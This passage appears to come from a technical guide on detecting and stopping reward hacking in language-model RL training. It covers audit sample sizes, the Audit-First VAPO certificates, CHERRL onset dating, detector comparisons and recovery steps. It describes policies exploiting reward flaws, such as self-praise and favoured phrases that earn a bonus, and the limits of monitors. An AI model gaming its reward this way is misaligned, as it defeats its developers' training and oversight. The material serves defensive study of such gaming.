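Suppose the tester wants to show at each checkpoint that the false share is below 10%. If it were exactly 10%, the chance of finding no errors among n accepted rollouts would be 0.9^n. A single test at the 5% level therefore needs 29 accepted rollouts with no errors. Dividing the 5% equally among ten audits gives each a level of 0.5%, which raises the number to 51, because 0.9^51 is about 0.0046. The chance that any of the ten audits wrongly clears a false share of 10% or more is then at most 5%.

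A larger sample can allow some errors:

| Wrong responses allowed | Accepted rollouts to label at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51 |
| 1 | 72 |
| 2 | 90 |

The tester has to choose a row before labelling. Someone who plans for 51 labels, finds one error and then continues to 72 has run two tests and needs to count both against the error budget.

If nobody knows how many checkpoints there will be, the shares can shrink over time so that they never add up to more than the budget. For example, the kth test can get 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, which is 1/2 for the first test, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. With a 5% budget, the first audit then needs 36 labels without an error and the tenth needs 74. Wang uses shares of this form in an algorithm that learns from verified outcomes and checks less often as the sample grows.

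### Certificates that expire when the policy changes

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the safety rule to individual updates. A control program can accept each proposed update, check it with a second verifier, or discard it. An accepted update is harmful if it pushes the policy in the opposite direction from the one the trusted check would give. The aim is to certify that the harmful share of accepted updates is below a limit, such as 8%.

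The researchers first write down a set of candidate rules with different thresholds. They run every rule on a set of examples and record its decisions, and only then look at the trusted labels, so that the labels can't influence the decisions. For each rule they calculate

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(h_t - \rho\, b_t\right) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3G/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here b is 1 if the rule accepts the update, h is 1 if the update is both accepted and harmful, and ρ is the limit. The square root is a safety margin that depends on the number of labels n, the number of candidate rules G and the permitted error δ. The factor of 3 is there because the certificate also covers how many updates the rule accepts and how often it calls the second verifier.

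A rule can be certified only if U is zero or less. Among the rules that meet all the requirements, the program picks the one with the highest guaranteed acceptance rate. If no rule qualifies, the program *fails closed*: it discards every update, so the policy stops learning. A certificate expires when the verifier or the policy that generates the rollouts changes. The next certificate needs new labels and its own share of the error budget.

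Even a rule that never accepts a harmful update can fail to get such a certificate if there are too few labels. Suppose there are 20 candidate rules, the confidence is 95%, the limit is 8%, and one such rule accepts 40% of updates. For that rule, the first part of the formula is −0.08 × 0.4 = −0.032. With 2,000 labels the margin is 0.042, so U is +0.010 and the program has to discard everything. Reducing the margin to 0.032 takes about 3,460 labels. If the run needs ten certificates and splits the error budget equally among them, each certificate needs about 4,590 labels.

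The paper doesn't seem to meet this requirement in its experiments. It lists 512 calibration examples for GSM8K and 200 for SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. At an 8% limit, 512 labels are too few to certify a rule that accepts 41% of updates, even if it is the only candidate and accepts nothing harmful. By the formula, the program should have discarded every update, but the paper reports that it accepted 41%, of which 7.0% were harmful. Certifying a harmful share that close to the limit would require more than 110,000 labels. Unless the researchers used many more labels than they list, the formula doesn't guarantee these measured figures.

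The margin is large partly because the formula ignores how rare harmful updates are and allows decisions to depend on one another through a shared budget for the second verifier. With 2,000 labels and a 40% acceptance rate, 800 updates are accepted. If they were independent and none was harmful, an ordinary binomial calculation with the same split of the error budget would put the harmful share below 0.9%. An empty certificate may therefore result from a loose formula rather than a bad verifier. A tester should calculate the margin before paying for labels.

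There is good reason for certificates to expire, though. When Hu and colleagues applied a rule certified on GSM8K to SVAMP without recalibrating it, 10.7% of accepted updates were harmful, above the 8% limit. Recalibrating on SVAMP lowered the share to 7.4%. Strict expiry is very demanding in ordinary GRPO, because every update changes the policy and would therefore require a new certificate. A practical compromise is to renew the certificate at fixed intervals and treat it as an estimate between renewals.

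### Dating the start of exploitation

To judge whether a rule stops a run in time, the tester needs to know when reward hacking (the policy's exploitation of errors in its reward) began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to identify when it starts, which they call the *onset*.

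In CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature, such as self-praise. The researchers can therefore track the score with and without the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on health questions and on instruction-following tasks, using four kinds of bonus for each. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

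The onset is the first step at which two measures both reach a threshold:

- the average difference between the rewarded score and the score without the bonus, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12
- the share of top-scoring answers that have the feature, with thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

Both measures are averages over five neighboring steps. Requiring both avoids counting a feature that was common before training or a gap with another cause. Each of the 12 pairs of thresholds gives a date. The researchers take the most frequent date as the onset and report the range from the earliest to the latest.

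| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings or reassuring phrases | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health | Particular closing words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | A three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The wide range for the three-part format shows that exploitation doesn't always begin at a single moment, and the starting point also depends on the definition used. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking once responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or once correctness falls below half the untrained model's rate. In the invented example from the previous section, the verifier accepts 180 wrong responses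 at step 100, while 450 responses are correct. The false share has reached 30%, but the policy isn't yet reward hacking under this definition. The definition makes sense for comparing finished runs, but a stopping rule based on it would probably trigger too late.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find the onset from the training log, without access to the separate scores. They measured how many steps each detector's date was from the onset and how far it fell outside the range, then added up the distances over the six runs:

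| Detector | Distance from onset | Distance outside range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |

The fixed monitor judged three examples at each of 16 steps, one step at a time, whereas the agents could compare early and late answers and choose where to look next. This probably explains most of the difference. The purpose-built agent's largest error, 82 steps, was on the three-part format, but its date there still fell within the range.

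These scores don't show that any detector could have stopped a run in time. Each detector had the complete log, including hundreds of steps after the onset. When the researchers ran a detector several times, they averaged its estimates of the onset and left out the attempts that raised no alarm. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test can't show how often a detector would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. For a stopping rule, an alarm 80 steps late is usually worse than one 80 steps early, but both get the same score.

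### How often to audit

Published onset times can help set the time between audits. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, one verifier's FPR was near 100% by about step 50, so audits 50 steps apart could have missed the whole change. In CHERRL, the earliest onset was at step 68. Over the 100 steps after an onset, the share of answers with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in every exploited run except the one with the three-part format.

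Based on these figures, auditing every 10 steps for the first 100 steps and every 25 steps after that seems a reasonable starting point, because it would give several audits during even the fastest of these changes. The amount of training in a step varies widely between setups, so a tester with a larger batch or a higher learning rate may need shorter intervals. Labelling also delays the alarm. If experts take a day to label a sample and the run completes 50 steps a day, the alarm will come at least 50 steps late unless training waits for the result.

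Doubling the number of audits from 10 to 20 only slightly increases the size of each one. For a 10% limit, the zero-error sample grows from 51 to 57 accepted rollouts per audit, but the total more than doubles, from 510 to 1,140.

Knowing in advance when a policy is likely to find an exploit would save labels. *SimHack* (2026) studied this timing in 325 training runs on LeetCode problems. The untrained policy's exploit rate was not enough to predict when exploitation would start, which also depended on the training settings and on chance. Sampling more rollouts per prompt made exploitation start earlier, and ordering the prompts from easy to hard made it worse. The paper's simulator predicted start times better than five real runs with the same settings did, so a few pilot runs are a weak basis for delaying the first audit.

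In CHERRL, the features that appeared most often in good answers were exploited first. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and its exploitation began after step 450 on both tasks. For the reassuring phrases and particular words, the odds were about equal, and exploitation began by step 116. This pattern comes from six runs, but a tester can calculate the same odds from an early audit and first watch the features most closely linked to success.

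The interval between audits can also depend on how much the reward has risen. To analyze finished runs, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) selected a new checkpoint each time the reward had risen by a set amount since the last selection. It saved checkpoints every 2, 5 or 10 steps, with shorter gaps for tasks where the policy's behavior changed suddenly. In a live run, this method would concentrate audits where the policy is changing quickly. It also needs a maximum gap between audits, since a policy can keep getting worse after its reward has leveled off.

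*EvalStop* (2026) estimated how much computation frequent checks save on a shared training platform that ends jobs early when their evaluation scores show exploitation. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. The jobs appear to be simulated, since the researchers set the noise in the scores and the share of jobs with exploitation themselves, so savings on real jobs could be quite different.

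There seems to be no published case of such a rule stopping a real RLVR run. In CHERRL, the researchers dated the onsets after training. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found only afterwards that their medical run had peaked at step 200. Developers may well use stopping rules without publishing them, but for now the case for any particular limit rests on calculation and on experiments with finished or simulated runs.

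### What to do after a stop

When a run pauses, the tester should first check that the alarm was real. The policy is frozen, so it won't drift while the tester labels a new random sample of perhaps 100 accepted rollouts from the same checkpoint. This sample shouldn't include the labels that set off the alarm, because an alarm tends to come when the labels happen to look worse than usual. If the new false share is well below the limit, the run can continue with the score reset to zero.

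If the alarm was real, the steps are:

1. *Find the onset.* Label saved rollouts from a checkpoint halfway between the last good audit and the stop, then halve the interval again. With checkpoints every 10 steps, about three rounds are enough to narrow down 100 steps. Once the false positives share a recognizable feature, a program can count that feature at every checkpoint, which is faster and dates the onset more precisely.
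2. *Repair the verifier.* Group the false positives by cause and add checks one at a time, as Ray did with the loose verifiers, measuring both error rates after each.
3. *Retest on fresh cases.* The responses that revealed the fault show only that the repair works on them. Generate new cases with the same fault, add correct responses that look similar, and repeat the earlier tests in case the repair broke something else.
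4. *Resume from a checkpoint before the onset.* If the range of possible onsets is wide, use a checkpoint from before its earliest date.

The tester can reuse the labels from earlier audits in step 3. The trusted check's judgement of a response doesn't depend on the verifier, so the tester can run the repaired verifier on the labelled rollouts and recalculate its error rates without new labels. Those rollouts need to keep their original sampling weights. The tester should exclude any used to guide the repair, since they would make the new verifier look better than it is.

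Resuming from the checkpoint where the run stopped is risky, even with a perfect verifier. If nearly all of the policy's responses are wrong in the same way, the verifier will reject whole groups of rollouts, which then provide no training signal. An earlier checkpoint still produces enough correct responses to learn from. The training program should also restore the optimizer state saved with that checkpoint, because the current state contains a running average of recent updates, including those that reinforced the exploit. If the program refreshed the reference model after the exploit began, it should restore the older copy too. Otherwise, the penalty for drifting from the reference would pull the policy back towards the exploit.

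Sometimes nobody can repair the verifier, for example when the reward comes from another company's model. The run can then continue if part of its reward comes from a reliable check that is practical to run, as in the targeted audits of Li and colleagues. The limit for pausing should still apply.

A repaired verifier counts as a new one, so the tester has to decide again whether to start the run, and the first audits after the restart should be close together. A tester who gives every restart a full 5% error budget will eventually approve a bad verifier by chance, so it helps to decide in advance how many restarts to allow and divide the 5% among them.
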